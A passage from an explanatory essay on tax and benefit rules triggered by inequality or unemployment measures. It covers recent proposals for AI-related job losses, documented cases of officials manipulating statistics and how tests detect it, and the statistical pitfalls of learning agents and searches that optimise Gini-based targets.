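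Under full indexing, taxes close the whole gap between the actual distribution and the target, while partial indexing closes a set fraction of it. If a group's share of income rises from 10 to 11.6 percent, full indexing returns it to 10 percent, and one-sixteenth indexing lowers it to 11.5 percent.

Burman and colleagues calculated the tax rates that would have restored the 1979 and 1994 distributions in 2002. They first simplified the tax code, for instance by taxing capital gains like wages, which put the starting top rate at 34.7 percent. They ran one set of simulations with taxable income held fixed and another in which people reported less income as their tax rate rose.

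| Target year | Part of the gap closed | Top rate, income fixed | Top rate, income responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | All | 54% | over 60% |
| 1979 | All | 77% | 69.5% |
| 1979 | One-sixteenth | 41.6% | – |

In the model with responses, a rate above 75 percent would reduce revenue. Even with the top four rates at 69.5 percent, the share of the top 1 percent stayed more than a third above its 1979 level. The model could meet the 1979 target only when the distribution within the richest fifth was left out, and even then the top rate was very high. The experiment is severe because it reverses 23 years of rising inequality at once, but its results are a good argument for partial indexing.

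The results also show that a graduated response can be steep. Restoring the 1979 distribution means cutting the top 1 percent's share from 11.4 to 7.5 percent. With income fixed, closing one-sixteenth of that gap (about 0.24 percentage points) required raising the top rate by 6.9 points, and closing all of it required 42.3 points. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the measured share could therefore move the top rate by 1 to 3 points under full indexing. Partial indexing reduces the response to both errors and real changes.

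Tax statistics have little sampling error, but the preliminary figures came out about two years after the filing season, too late to set the current year's rates. Burman and colleagues suggest collecting a premium of perhaps 1 percent of taxable income and paying rebates once the income distribution is known. Without this adjustment, the tax could be badly timed. The stock market bubble raised top incomes until 1999, and inequality then fell until 2002, so a rule with a two-year delay would have responded to the peak when high incomes were already falling.

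A moving average would reduce the effect of one odd year, though Burman and colleagues note that it also weakens the insurance. Recessions are harder to handle because, if the incomes of the rich fall furthest, symmetric indexing raises taxes on poor households during a slump. The proposed remedy is to postpone those increases until total income has grown for several quarters. This is sensible, but it adds a threshold to a system designed to work without one, and it relies on politicians to let the postponed increases go ahead.

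### Proposals of 2026 that follow unemployment

Several American proposals of 2026 apply the same idea to job losses from artificial intelligence, mostly with unemployment as the index. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in the House on 6 August, would tax AI companies to pay for public jobs. A company would owe a percentage of its AI revenue or a percentage of the value of the tokens its models process, whichever is more. Tokens are the small units of data in which companies measure AI use. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the rates start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and rise as unemployment increases.

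According to the summary in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill uses U-4, an official unemployment rate that also counts discouraged workers, who have stopped looking because they believe no job is available. Formulas in the bill set the higher tax rates.

In June, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) published a framework with three tiers of policy. At about 5 percent unemployment, it recommends preparation, such as investment accounts for all citizens and insurance against lower wages. At about 10 percent, it adds longer unemployment benefits and rules on how quickly firms replace workers. If unemployment exceeds historical peaks, it considers lasting income support and new taxes.

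Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April while running for the House. Direct payments would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to the policy memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Bores names three triggers in *AI Is Moving Fast*: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, wage compression in affected sectors, and rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth.

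| | Size of the jump | Averaging | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill | None, if the formulas start from 2 and 3 percent | None in PRIA's summary | Rates fall with unemployment, but not below 2 and 3 percent |
| Anthropic | Large steps between tiers | None stated | Temporary support ends as the labour market recovers; no figure |
| Bores | Payments begin at a threshold; no amount stated | "Sustained" declines; no period stated | None stated |

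The House bill is the least sensitive to noise, provided its formulas have no steps. If the token rate rose by one point for each point of unemployment, an error of 0.1 points in the unemployment rate would change the token rate by only 0.1 points.

Anthropic's tiers are scenarios with approximate figures, so a legislature would still have to choose the cutoffs, and the choice matters. In current data, American unemployment reached 10.0 percent in only one month of the Great Recession, October 2009, so a literal cutoff of 10 percent would have withheld the middle tier's help for nearly the whole slump. The phrase "historical peaks" could mean the 14.8 percent of April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent of 1933.

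Bores says his triggers would keep political discretion out of the decision, but without numbers somebody has to decide what counts as "sustained". Having three triggers also raises the risk of a false alarm, as repeated readings do.

However, part of his funding is graduated. The government would hold warrants, which are rights to buy shares in AI companies at a price well above today's. The warrants pay nothing until the share price passes that level and then pay more the further it rises, so the income grows gradually from zero instead of jumping.

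Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz intended to introduce a bill that would trigger an automatic response across government if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters. Requiring two quarters filters out a single bad reading but delays the response by at least six months. Unemployment was 4.3 percent in April 2026, as Semafor noted, well below the levels at which any of these unemployment triggers would bring a stronger response.

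Exit conditions are harder to write for job losses caused by AI than for those caused by recessions, because the AI losses may be permanent. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, which calls for temporary support, from an enduring restructuring, which calls for lasting support. It warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a restructuring worse by tying income more closely to employment. But at the start, a legislature can't tell from an unemployment rate of 10 percent which of the two is happening. It could make support temporary by default, require a review after a fixed period, and phase out payments gradually for people already receiving them if the support ends.

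### Telling AI from a recession

The unemployment rate does not identify the cause of unemployment. It stayed above 5.5 percent for more than two quarters during or after each of the recessions that began in 1990, 2001, 2007 and 2020, none of which AI caused. Schatz's trigger would have fired all four times, and the House bill's tax would have gone up. Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that the tax would ramp up if AI began to cause significant job losses, but under the bill, job losses from any cause would raise it.

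AI could also displace workers without raising the unemployment rate. Suppose 5 of every 100 people in the labour force are unemployed and 2 of them give up looking. The unemployment rate falls from 5 to 3.1 percent, although nobody has found a job. U-4, which includes discouraged workers, stays at 5 percent if both qualify, so it is a better choice for the bill. It still misses people who retire early or move to worse-paid jobs. Anthropic therefore recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income as well. Bores's participation trigger would catch early retirement, but participation also falls as the population ages.

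Output is a better clue to whether AI is causing job losses, because production falls along with employment in a recession but should hold steady or grow when AI replaces workers. Bores's productivity trigger uses this difference, but an ordinary recovery can still set it off, because firms often raise output for months before they hire, as they did after the 2001 recession. Comparing jobs that are heavily exposed to AI with similar jobs that are not would be more informative, but it would require the more detailed data on AI use that Anthropic wants governments to collect.

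How much the cause of unemployment matters depends on the policy being triggered. A worker who loses a job in an ordinary recession needs income as much as one replaced by an AI system, so benefits can reasonably follow total unemployment. Total unemployment is a less suitable index for a tax meant to make AI companies pay for the damage they do, because the tax would charge them more after a banking crisis.

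Supporters of the House bill can point to the tax base as a partial answer. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the computer scientist Serena Booth says the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job loss are wrong. This is true only if AI sales also stay low. If AI sells well because it helps people do their jobs, the tax could raise a lot of money at full employment, even at its starting rates.

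## Protecting the estimate from manipulation

Guard bands, averages and graduated responses deal with accidental errors. But a rule that raises a tax or releases money also gives people a reason to manipulate the estimate. Unlike accidental errors, which don't depend on where the cutoff is, deliberate ones are most likely when the estimate is close to it, because there they can change the outcome.

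### Three ways to move an index

The crudest way to manipulate the estimate is to falsify the data. According to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017), the authorities arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors, among other acts of sabotage. Someone who wanted a lower Gini index could delete a few rich households from the survey file. In the earlier example, omitting one millionaire out of 1,001 people lowered the index from 0.413 to 0.400.

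Officials can also manipulate an estimate without recording false numbers, by changing how or when they measure. For the Gini, they could switch from income to consumption. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *‘Effortless Perfection’*, describe a loophole of this kind in Chinese air-quality data. A city needed only 12 hours of readings to report a valid daily average for PM10, the small particles that cause most of the country's bad-air days. It could then discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

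Finally, people can change the real distribution in ways that move the index without changing what it is meant to track. The five incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 have a Gini of 0.40. If the city demolishes the poorest person's home and that person moves away, the Gini of the remaining four incomes is 0.33, although nobody is better off. The richest person could instead leave 30 of his 100 in a company he owns. His income would fall to 70 and the Gini of the five incomes to 0.33, but he would be as wealthy as before. In both cases 0.33 is the true Gini, so a perfect survey would report it and an auditor would find nothing wrong.

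Chinese cities sometimes briefly close factories to meet their air-quality targets. Ghanem and Zhang don't count this as manipulation, because the air really is cleaner on those days. But it is an inefficient way to reduce pollution, and the targets' designers presumably wanted lasting improvements.

### Why a threshold concentrates the incentive

Suppose an official can lower the published Gini by 0.005. In the running example, with a true value of exactly 0.40, this reduces the chance of the tax rise by 19 points, from 50 to 31 percent. With a standard error of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the reduction is only 10 points. The table shows the reduction, in percentage points, for true values above the threshold.

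| True Gini | No measurement error | Standard error 0.01 | Standard error 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.403 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.41 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.43 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

Without measurement error, the shift changes the outcome only when the true value is just above 0.40. Noise spreads the incentive to manipulate over more true values, but the total gain across all of them stays the same. Spreading the gain can still deter manipulation if cheating is risky. With a standard error of 0.02, for example, an official who would risk exposure only to raise the probability of the desired outcome by at least 15 percentage points would never make this shift.

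A graduated response has a similar effect. The earlier slope adds 10 points of tax as the estimate rises from 0.38 to 0.42, so lowering the estimate by 0.005 cuts the tax by 1.25 points almost anywhere on it.

Some remedies for repeated switching can make the effect of a single false reading last longer, which gives people more reason to manipulate the estimate. Suppose the tax goes on above 0.42 and off below 0.38, the true value is 0.40, and the tax is on. One false reading of 0.379 ends the tax, and noise would then take 44 years on average to push a reading above 0.42 and restore it. A dwell time also prolongs the effect of a false reading, but for less time. A three-year average reduces the effect, since lowering one year's figure by 0.005 lowers the average by less than 0.002.

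### Ghost residents in Spain

Foremny, Jofre-Monseny and Solé-Ollé (2017), in *‘Ghost citizens’*, studied a population threshold in Spain. The central government gives towns a grant for each resident, and the rate rises by 17 percent when a town passes 5,000 people. In 2005 the rate was 96 euros below the threshold and 113 euros above. The higher rate covers every resident, so the person who took a town over the threshold brought in about 85,000 euros a year, compared with about 100 euros for an extra resident elsewhere in the range.

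Since 1998 the count has come from registers that the towns keep themselves. In the economists' model, a town that adds $e$ non-existent residents expects to gain

$$(1-p)\,\alpha e - p\,\theta e$$

where $\alpha$ is the grant per resident, $p$ is the chance of detection (which rises with $e$) and $\theta$ is the cost per false resident if the town is caught. If the false residents take the town past a threshold of $\hat{r}$ people, it also expects about $(1-p)\,\beta\hat{r}$, where $\beta$ is the increase in the rate. Towns a little below the threshold therefore have good reason to jump over it, while towns further away do not. The result should be a gap in the distribution of town sizes just below 5,000 and a pile just above.

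The data fit this prediction. About 10 percent of the towns that should have had just under 5,000 residents were missing from that range. The exaggeration averaged around 60 residents but reached 1,000 in extreme cases. If towns of all sizes responded to the grant as the average town near the threshold did, false residents would cost about 40 million euros a year. This figure is less certain than the gap below 5,000, because most towns are far from any threshold.

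A town could also reach 5,000 by attracting real residents, so the pile of towns just above that number doesn't prove cheating by itself. But the pile was absent from the national census, which the central statistical office runs, and towns close to the threshold weren't building unusually many houses. The pile also almost disappeared after 2005, when the office began requiring immigrants from outside the EU to renew their registration every two years. Before that, many had left the country without telling anyone, and towns had little reason to remove them from the register.

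Much of this involved neglect or persuasion rather than forgery. The mayor of Cardona, a small town near Barcelona, wrote to all residents asking them to help enlarge the register so the town would not lose money. In Santa Cruz de Tenerife, an audit released in 2009 found nearly 15,000 ghost residents, about 7 percent of the population, and evidence of fraudulent identity documents. The mayor of Las Palmas, the largest city in the Canary Islands, estimated that his city had lost 6.5 million euros in grants as a result.

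Belgium has a similar grant, but researchers found no false counts there. Instead, population and housing construction grew faster in municipalities approaching a threshold. Foremny and colleagues suggest that strict monitoring may explain the difference, since towns that can't falsify the count have to change the real population to reach a threshold.

### Poverty scores in Colombia

In the 1990s Colombia began to give every poor family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its housing, schooling, income and household members. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program that calculated the scores, but municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records that municipalities collected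 on about 18 million people between 1994 and 2003.

At first, officials mainly manipulated the timing of interviews. Many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the mayoral elections of 1997. Some time after July of that year, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials. In 1998 a sharp drop appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the limit of 47, with many families just below it and few just above. The drop grew over the following years. National household surveys, whose answers had no effect on anyone's benefits, showed no such drop.

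Camacho and Conover also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, so in most places nobody had overwritten the final number, but the answers themselves looked suspicious. About 415,000 people were in families whose answers were almost identical to those of other families in the same municipality and month, and 97 percent of them scored below the limit. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor.

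The drop was larger in municipalities with closer elections, which suggests that mayors were using the scores to win votes. It was smaller where more people read newspapers or there were more community organisations, but the economists describe this evidence as only suggestive, and such places may differ in other ways too.

### Testing for a jump

In 2008 the economist Justin McCrary proposed a test for this kind of break. If nobody can control a measure exactly, values just below a cutoff should be about as common as values just above it. The analyst sorts the readings into narrow bins, fits a separate curve to the counts on each side of the cutoff, and compares the heights of the two curves at the cutoff:

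$$\hat\theta = \ln f^{+} - \ln f^{-}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{24}{5\,nh}\left(\frac{1}{f^{+}}+\frac{1}{f^{-}}\right)}$$

Here $f^{+}$ and $f^{-}$ are the heights just above and just below the cutoff, $n$ is the number of readings, and $h$ is the bandwidth, the distance from the cutoff over which the analyst fits each curve. Suppose a city reports its pollution every day for ten years, and the bandwidth is 30 micrograms. If 0.6 percent of days fall in each microgram just below the cutoff and 0.4 percent in each microgram just above, the log difference is −0.41, with a standard error of 0.135. That is three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

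Ghanem and Zhang applied the test to 113 Chinese cities, using data from 2001 to 2010. The central government counted each day with a pollution index of up to 100 as a "blue-sky day", and the share of such days affected how it rated local officials. For PM10, the test flagged 61 cities. At the 5 percent significance level used, it would have flagged about six by chance. They found no comparable evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue-sky. In a separate comparison of similar cities, suspicious figures were most common on days with good visibility and little wind, when residents would have had trouble noticing that the official number was too low.

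A jump can occur without manipulation, however. China's index converts pollution into points at different rates above and below 100. For sulphur dioxide, this makes values just above 100 about three times as common as values just below, even with honest data. Ghanem and Zhang avoided the problem by testing the underlying concentrations. Factory closures can also cause many readings to bunch somewhat below the cutoff, but they shouldn't produce a sharp jump at the cutoff, because weather keeps a city from choosing its pollution level exactly. This argument doesn't apply to measures that people can control precisely, such as population, since a town with 4,998 residents can honestly reach a threshold of 5,000 by recruiting two more.

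The test can also miss manipulation. If a city subtracts the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution shifts and no jump appears. Putting yarn in a detector might have a similar effect.

The main problem in detecting manipulation of a Gini rule is a lack of data. With the spread of true values assumed earlier, fifty states would produce about 60 readings within 0.005 of the cutoff in ten years. Without manipulation, about 33 would fall below the cutoff and 27 above. If officials moved a third of the readings just above the cutoff to just below it, the split would become 42 to 18, which a simple count could detect. A single country with one reading a year would need about 500 years to produce 60 such readings.

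### Hunger figures just below 20 percent

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a system for rating food crises, and it guides about six billion dollars of aid a year. In each area, a working group of analysts from UN agencies, charities and local institutions estimates the share of people in crisis or worse. At 20 percent, the area's rating changes from "stressed" to "crisis", which calls for urgent action. In interviews with researchers, more than 20 aid officials and analysts described a common concern that the working groups inflate their numbers, and some suspected that the groups did so to attract money.

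*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025), a study in Nature Food, found the opposite. It sorted 9,394 assessments from 33 countries into steps of 5 percentage points and compared the count in each step with a smooth curve. The 15 percent step, the last one below the threshold, had 46 percent more assessments than expected. The 20 percent step had only 3 percent fewer than expected, which is not statistically significant, while the 25 percent step had 15 percent fewer and the 30 percent step had 19 percent fewer. This is odd, because groups avoiding the threshold should have left the largest gap at 20 percent.

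For 1,849 assessments, the researchers also had the survey indicators the working groups had used. A simple average of these indicators gives 293.1 million people in crisis or worse, compared with the official 226.9 million. By a rough calculation, avoiding the threshold explains only about 6.5 percent of the difference. The groups' estimates were furthest below the average when the indicators disagreed most, which suggests that analysts chose cautious numbers when they were uncertain. They may also have feared being accused of exaggeration.

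The average is not necessarily correct, since local analysts may have good reasons to trust one indicator more than another. The study checked this by leaving out each indicator in turn, and the undercount remained. The groups may also have allowed for food aid that was already on its way. Whatever the cause, areas can cluster below a threshold without anyone cheating. The harm is similar to that of cheating, because an area reported at 15 percent when the true figure is 22 percent misses the rating that would call for urgent help.

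### Pressure on statistical offices

A government that controls the statistical office can pressure its officials instead of falsifying figures itself. On 1 August 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier, the bureau had reported weak job growth for July and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump claimed that the numbers were rigged but gave no evidence. The bureau routinely revises its figures because some employers respond late, although these revisions were unusually large.

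The same bureau produces the unemployment rates used in the Sahm rule and to decide when to extend unemployment benefits. The dismissal doesn't show that any of the bureau's figures were false before or afterwards. But if a large revision can get the head of the bureau fired, later heads have a reason to make revisions smaller or to delay them. If they did, testing a rule on past data would miss some of its wrong decisions.

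Central control can also replace local manipulation with national manipulation. Foremny and colleagues describe Stephan Litschig's study of Brazil, where the central government was responsible for the population figures behind a similar grant and inflated them for municipalities run by its political allies. Spain's remedy was a stronger central office, but greater transparency seems a better remedy for a case like Brazil's.

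### Independent measurement and several indicators

The most direct defence is to take measurement away from people who gain or lose by the result. China did this for air pollution by installing automatic monitors. Greenstone, He and colleagues found that reported pollution rose when the monitors arrived, although satellite measurements showed no change in air quality. Online searches for face masks then tripled, so the earlier figures had probably led people to protect themselves too little. Automatic sensors can still be tampered with, as in Xi'an, where officials stuffed cotton yarn into them.

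A second measure from an independent source can expose manipulation of the first. US embassies and consulates ran their own pollution monitors in five large Chinese cities, and the readings differed significantly from those of local government stations, according to *Local Monitoring Stations Under-report Air Pollution in China*. For a Gini rule, tax records could similarly check a household survey.

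The rule itself can also use several measures. If the tax rises only when all of them are above 0.40, a government that wants to avoid the tax has to manipulate only one. If one measure above 0.40 is enough to raise the tax, the government has to manipulate them all, but chance errors cause more false triggers.

The median is a good compromise. Suppose a rule uses three estimates with independent standard errors of 0.01, the true value is at the threshold of 0.40, and an official lowers one estimate by 0.045. If the rule uses their average, the chance of the tax rise falls from 50 percent to 0.5 percent. If it uses the median, the chance falls only to 25 percent, because the tax still rises when both unaltered estimates are above 0.40. This protection depends on having separate sources, because three indices calculated from one survey all change when someone deletes rich households from it.

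### Audits and fixed methods

Audits deter cheating only if a town that is caught loses more than its undeserved gain. Spain's statistical office could lower a town's count but not fine the town, and only a court could punish fraud. With no penalty ($\theta = 0$ in the formula for ghost residents), a town gains on average by cheating unless detection is certain. With a penalty of three times the false gain, it gains on average only if the chance of detection is below 25 percent. Auditors can concentrate on places close to a threshold, where the incentive is strongest, but they should also check some others at random. Otherwise a place that exaggerated enough to be well past the threshold would escape an audit.

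A fixed method limits the choices officials can make after seeing the data. A law can specify the definition of income, the survey, the treatment of missing answers and the date of publication. If the method has to change, the office can publish figures from both the old and new methods for a few years to show how much of a change in the index comes from the method.

Fixing and publishing a formula also makes it easier to cheat. In Colombia, the break in the scores appeared only after officials had learned how the scoring worked. Keeping the formula secret would be a poor solution, because predictability is one of the main reasons to have a rule. Secrecy would also have been less necessary in Colombia if the officials who knew the formula hadn't controlled the interviews.

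None of this prevents people from changing the real distribution, though a better definition of the population or of income sometimes can. If the city in the earlier example keeps counting everyone who lived there at the start, the evicted person stays in the data and the Gini remains 0.40. If income includes an owner's share of the profits a company retains, the richest person's income is still 100. But each correction makes the index harder to measure, and no designer can foresee every way around it.

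### Blurred cutoffs and the theory of falsified tests

A government could also make the cutoff unpredictable by drawing it at random after the office has published the estimate. If the draw comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a shift of 0.005 changes the chance of the tax rise by at most 9 percentage points, instead of 20. But with the spread of true values assumed earlier, the number of mistakes rises from 96 to about 200 per 1,000 readings. A slope also spreads out the incentive to manipulate the estimate, without requiring a random draw.

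*Test Design Under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) makes a theoretical case for some randomness. It models a test used to decide whether to approve something. The decision-maker wants to approve only cases that meet a standard, but an agent who always wants approval can falsify the test's input at a cost. The best test has a stricter pass mark than the real standard.

To see why, suppose there is no measurement error, and lowering the reported Gini by 0.01 costs a government a quarter of what it gains by avoiding the tax. With a cutoff of 0.40, it would falsify the figure at any true value between 0.40 and 0.44. With a cutoff of 0.36, a government with a true value above 0.40 would have to spend more than it could gain, so it accepts the tax. One with a true value between 0.36 and 0.40 falsifies the figure and avoids a tax it shouldn't face. All the decisions are right with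 the lower cutoff, although many of the published figures are false.

A strict pass mark is not enough when falsification costs little relative to the gain from passing. If each 0.01 of falsification cost only a twentieth of that gain, the cutoff would have to be 0.20, which is lower than the Gini of almost any country. Perez-Richet and Skreta's optimal test therefore also approves some cases that fail the standard, with a probability that makes cheating not worthwhile. In the tax example, a government with a Gini above 0.40 would sometimes escape the tax by lottery.

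The result is proved for a model with demanding assumptions. The designer has to know how much falsification costs and commit to the lottery in advance, and the test can have no unintentional measurement error. The model also treats false figures as harmless if the decision is right. That is hard to accept for a national statistic, which researchers, voters and other government programmes also use.

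Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study decisions that vary gradually with the data instead of changing at a threshold. In their model, people differ in the quality the decision maker cares about and in their ability to manipulate the data, and they manipulate more when the decision depends more strongly on the data. Frankel and Kartik prove that the decision maker should commit to using the data less than the data alone would justify.

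A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a government gives each area a grant equal to $b$ times its measured need, where both are deviations from the average. True need has a variance of 1. Manipulation adds an independent error with a variance of $b^2$, so it grows as the grant depends more on the measure. The average squared difference between the grant and the true need is

$$(1-b)^2 + b^4$$

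If the government takes the data at face value ($b = 1$), the error is 1, no better than ignoring the data ($b = 0$). If it keeps adjusting $b$ to fit the latest data, $b$ ends up at 0.68, with an error of 0.318. The best choice is $b = 0.59$, which lowers the error to 0.289 because areas manipulate less.

The improvement is only 9 percent here, and it depends on areas differing in how much they manipulate. If they all exaggerated by the same amount, the government could subtract it. Keeping $b$ at 0.59 also takes discipline, because the data are cleaner at that level and a statistician who analysed them would recommend 0.74. A government that followed such advice each year would gradually return to 0.68 and lose the improvement.

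## When a learning agent applies the rule

A learning agent is a program that improves its decisions by trial and error. It may compute the Gini index thousands of times while it searches for a good policy (its rule for choosing actions), whereas a government reads the index once a year. Most work on such agents uses simulated economies. The simulation records every household's income, so the Gini of a single run has no sampling error. But the Gini varies between runs because households start with different wealth and have different luck. A designer usually wants to know what a policy does in general, so the true value is the policy's average Gini over all possible runs, and a single run gives only a noisy estimate of it.

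### How the Gini index enters an agent

The simplest method is to make equality part of the agent's goal. *The AI Economist* (2020) trains a simulated tax planner to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, which it defines as one minus a rescaled Gini index of wealth. In *TaxAI* (2023), one version of the government loses reward in proportion to the income Gini multiplied by the wealth Gini. Neither goal contains a threshold, so a small error in the index causes only a small error in the reward, as with a graduated tax.

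Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, used the Gini to choose the tax rules of a small simulated society. Its 200 members, ten of whom try to evade the tax, pay into a common fund that grows by 5 percent each round and then goes back to them. The rules set five tax rates, five shares of the fund, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far, searched for the rules that gave the highest equality score (one minus twice the Gini) after ten rounds. The best rules it found scored 0.95, equivalent to an average Gini of 0.025, compared with about 0.33 at the start.

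Each score was an average over 500 runs. Montes and Sierra give no standard error for the winner, but it is probably tiny. Even if the final Gini had a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs, the standard error of the average would be only 0.0004. What the index does not measure mattered more than this error. The rules that were best for equality scored −0.28 for punishing evaders, on a scale from −1 to 1, and most evaders ended up among the richest members.

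A designer can also set a limit on the index. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2024) simulates a truck that delivers water to four villages during a drought. Equity is one minus the Gini coefficient of water per person, and it should never fall below a floor of 0.7. In one test run, a policy trained to respect this floor never fell below it. Over 1,000 random starting points, however, the same policy was below the floor about 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.65 percent for a policy trained without the floor. When the truck was restricted to deliveries that were nearly the most equal available at each step, the floor-trained policy was below the floor 3.56 percent of the time and the other policy at least 18 percent.

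Some random starts are already below the floor, so no policy could have avoided every violation. The paper reports averages without confidence intervals, though with 1,000 starts they are probably fairly precise. The clean test run was weak evidence on its own.

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a language model set new tax rates for seven income brackets. Its instructions list the incomes and wealth of 50 simulated households, along with past tax rates and equality scores. In the published example, the equality score moves from 0.66 to 0.67, and the model gets no information about how much of this change could be due to chance.

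The wealth figures in that example have a Gini of 0.330. If the 50 households are a random sample of a larger population, the influence formula described earlier gives a standard error of 0.026, more than twice the observed change. The change is estimated more precisely than the level, because the households stay the same from month to month. The score also depends on the formula used. One minus the Gini gives 0.67, while the formula in the paper's appendix, which corrects for small populations, gives 0.66.

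Wang and colleagues conclude that, over 120 months, the language model balanced equality and productivity better than the American federal income tax or a standard formula for optimal taxes. They repeated the test with two other language models and got broadly similar results. But they do not describe repeated runs with the same model and settings, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage was luck.

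A third option is to stop the simulation when inequality gets too high. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates competing governments, each with 100 households. A run lasts up to 300 years, but from year 21 it ends as soon as any group's income Gini exceeds 0.469 or its wealth Gini exceeds 0.85. A government earns nothing after the run ends, so it has a reason to stay below these limits.

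The stopping rule applies every year and makes no allowance for chance variation. Suppose a group's income Gini averages 0.42 and varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.016, roughly the standard error for 100 people with the five incomes used earlier. The chance of exceeding 0.469 is 0.1 percent in a given year, but about 27 percent over 280 years. With five such groups, the chance that at least one ends the run is 79 percent. The trained governments had average income Ginis between 0.26 and 0.37, so their risk was lower. False stops are more likely early in training, when policies are still poor.

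Guo and colleagues report 95 percent intervals based on 20 test runs. In the game with two groups, their method lowered the income Gini by 1.38 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) compared with a simpler method, which is far more than chance would explain. They also report a 4.9 percent reduction in the wealth Gini, or 1.10 points, but this could be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 1.7 points if the two sets of runs are independent. The intervals also leave out any differences that training the governments again from scratch would produce.

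| Agent | Use of the Gini | Allowance for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Search for tax rules | Score to maximise | Average of 500 runs, no standard error |
| Water truck | Score to maximise, with a floor | Average of 1,000 starts, no intervals |
| Language model that sets taxes | Score shown in the instructions | None shown to the model |
| Competing governments | Part of the reward, and a limit that ends the run | Intervals for the results, no margin in the limit |

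*Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (2024), a simulation of rules that discriminate against the poor, reports the standard deviation of the Gini for each combination of rules. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) propose a general score for how well a rule serves a value. The score is an average over every possible course of events, which they treat as equally likely for simplicity. If a policy had a 99 percent chance of a Gini of 0.38 and a 1 percent chance of 0.60, equal weights would give an average of 0.49, but the expected value is 0.382. They acknowledge that their score also does not account for uncertainty about people's preferences.

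### Picking the best of many noisy candidates

Chance errors get worse when an agent searches through many policies. Suppose an agent may only use a policy with a Gini below 0.40, and it tests 100 candidates that all have a true Gini of 0.41. If each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01, as in the running example, each candidate has a 15.9 percent chance of testing below 0.40, so about 16 pass by luck. The lowest of the 100 estimates averages 0.385, so the agent would report a policy that seems comfortably within the limit.

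The error grows with the number of candidates. The last column of the table gives the estimate a candidate would need if the designer wanted at most a 5 percent chance of any wrong pass. This assumes the worst case, in which every candidate has a true value just above 0.40.

| Candidates tested | Expected number that pass, true value 0.41 | Average lowest estimate | Estimate needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
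| 1 | 0.16 | 0.410 | 0.384 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.395 | 0.374 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.385 | 0.367 |
| 1,000 | 159 | 0.378 | 0.361 |

With 100 candidates, each may have only a 0.05 percent chance of passing wrongly if the chance of at least one wrong pass is to stay at about 5 percent, since $1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{100}$ is about 5 percent. To pass, a candidate's estimate must therefore be at least 3.28 standard errors below 0.40, which means 0.367 or lower. This cutoff also rejects many good policies. A policy with a true value of 0.37 would pass only 39 percent of the time.

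In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the best estimate usually turns out worse than its estimate, because errors in its favor helped get it selected. Their remedy is the shrinkage described earlier for a single reading. Suppose the candidates' true values vary around 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of 100 estimates then averages about 0.375, but that candidate's true value averages 0.392, which is better than most but 0.017 or 0.018 worse than its estimate. If all the candidates are equally good, shrinkage moves the estimate all the way back to 0.41.

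A genetic search can also preserve lucky scores. The algorithm in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) carries the best candidates into the next generation, so that the top score never falls, and stops when a score passes a high threshold. If it keeps a candidate's first score without retesting, the top score can rise through luck alone. This effect would be negligible with 500 runs per score, but much larger if an agent scored each candidate on a single run.

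In a simulator, the easiest remedy is to run each candidate more times. With 25 times as many runs, the standard error falls to 0.002 and the lowest of the 100 estimates averages 0.405, so almost no candidate would pass wrongly. Testing all candidates on the same random starts also makes comparisons fairer, because luck affects them alike, but it doesn't make each candidate's estimate more accurate. If the errors were identical, all 100 candidates would pass together 16 percent of the time and otherwise none would.

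When the estimates come from real households, the designer cannot do more runs and has to set aside some of the data for a final test.

### Testing on data the search has not seen

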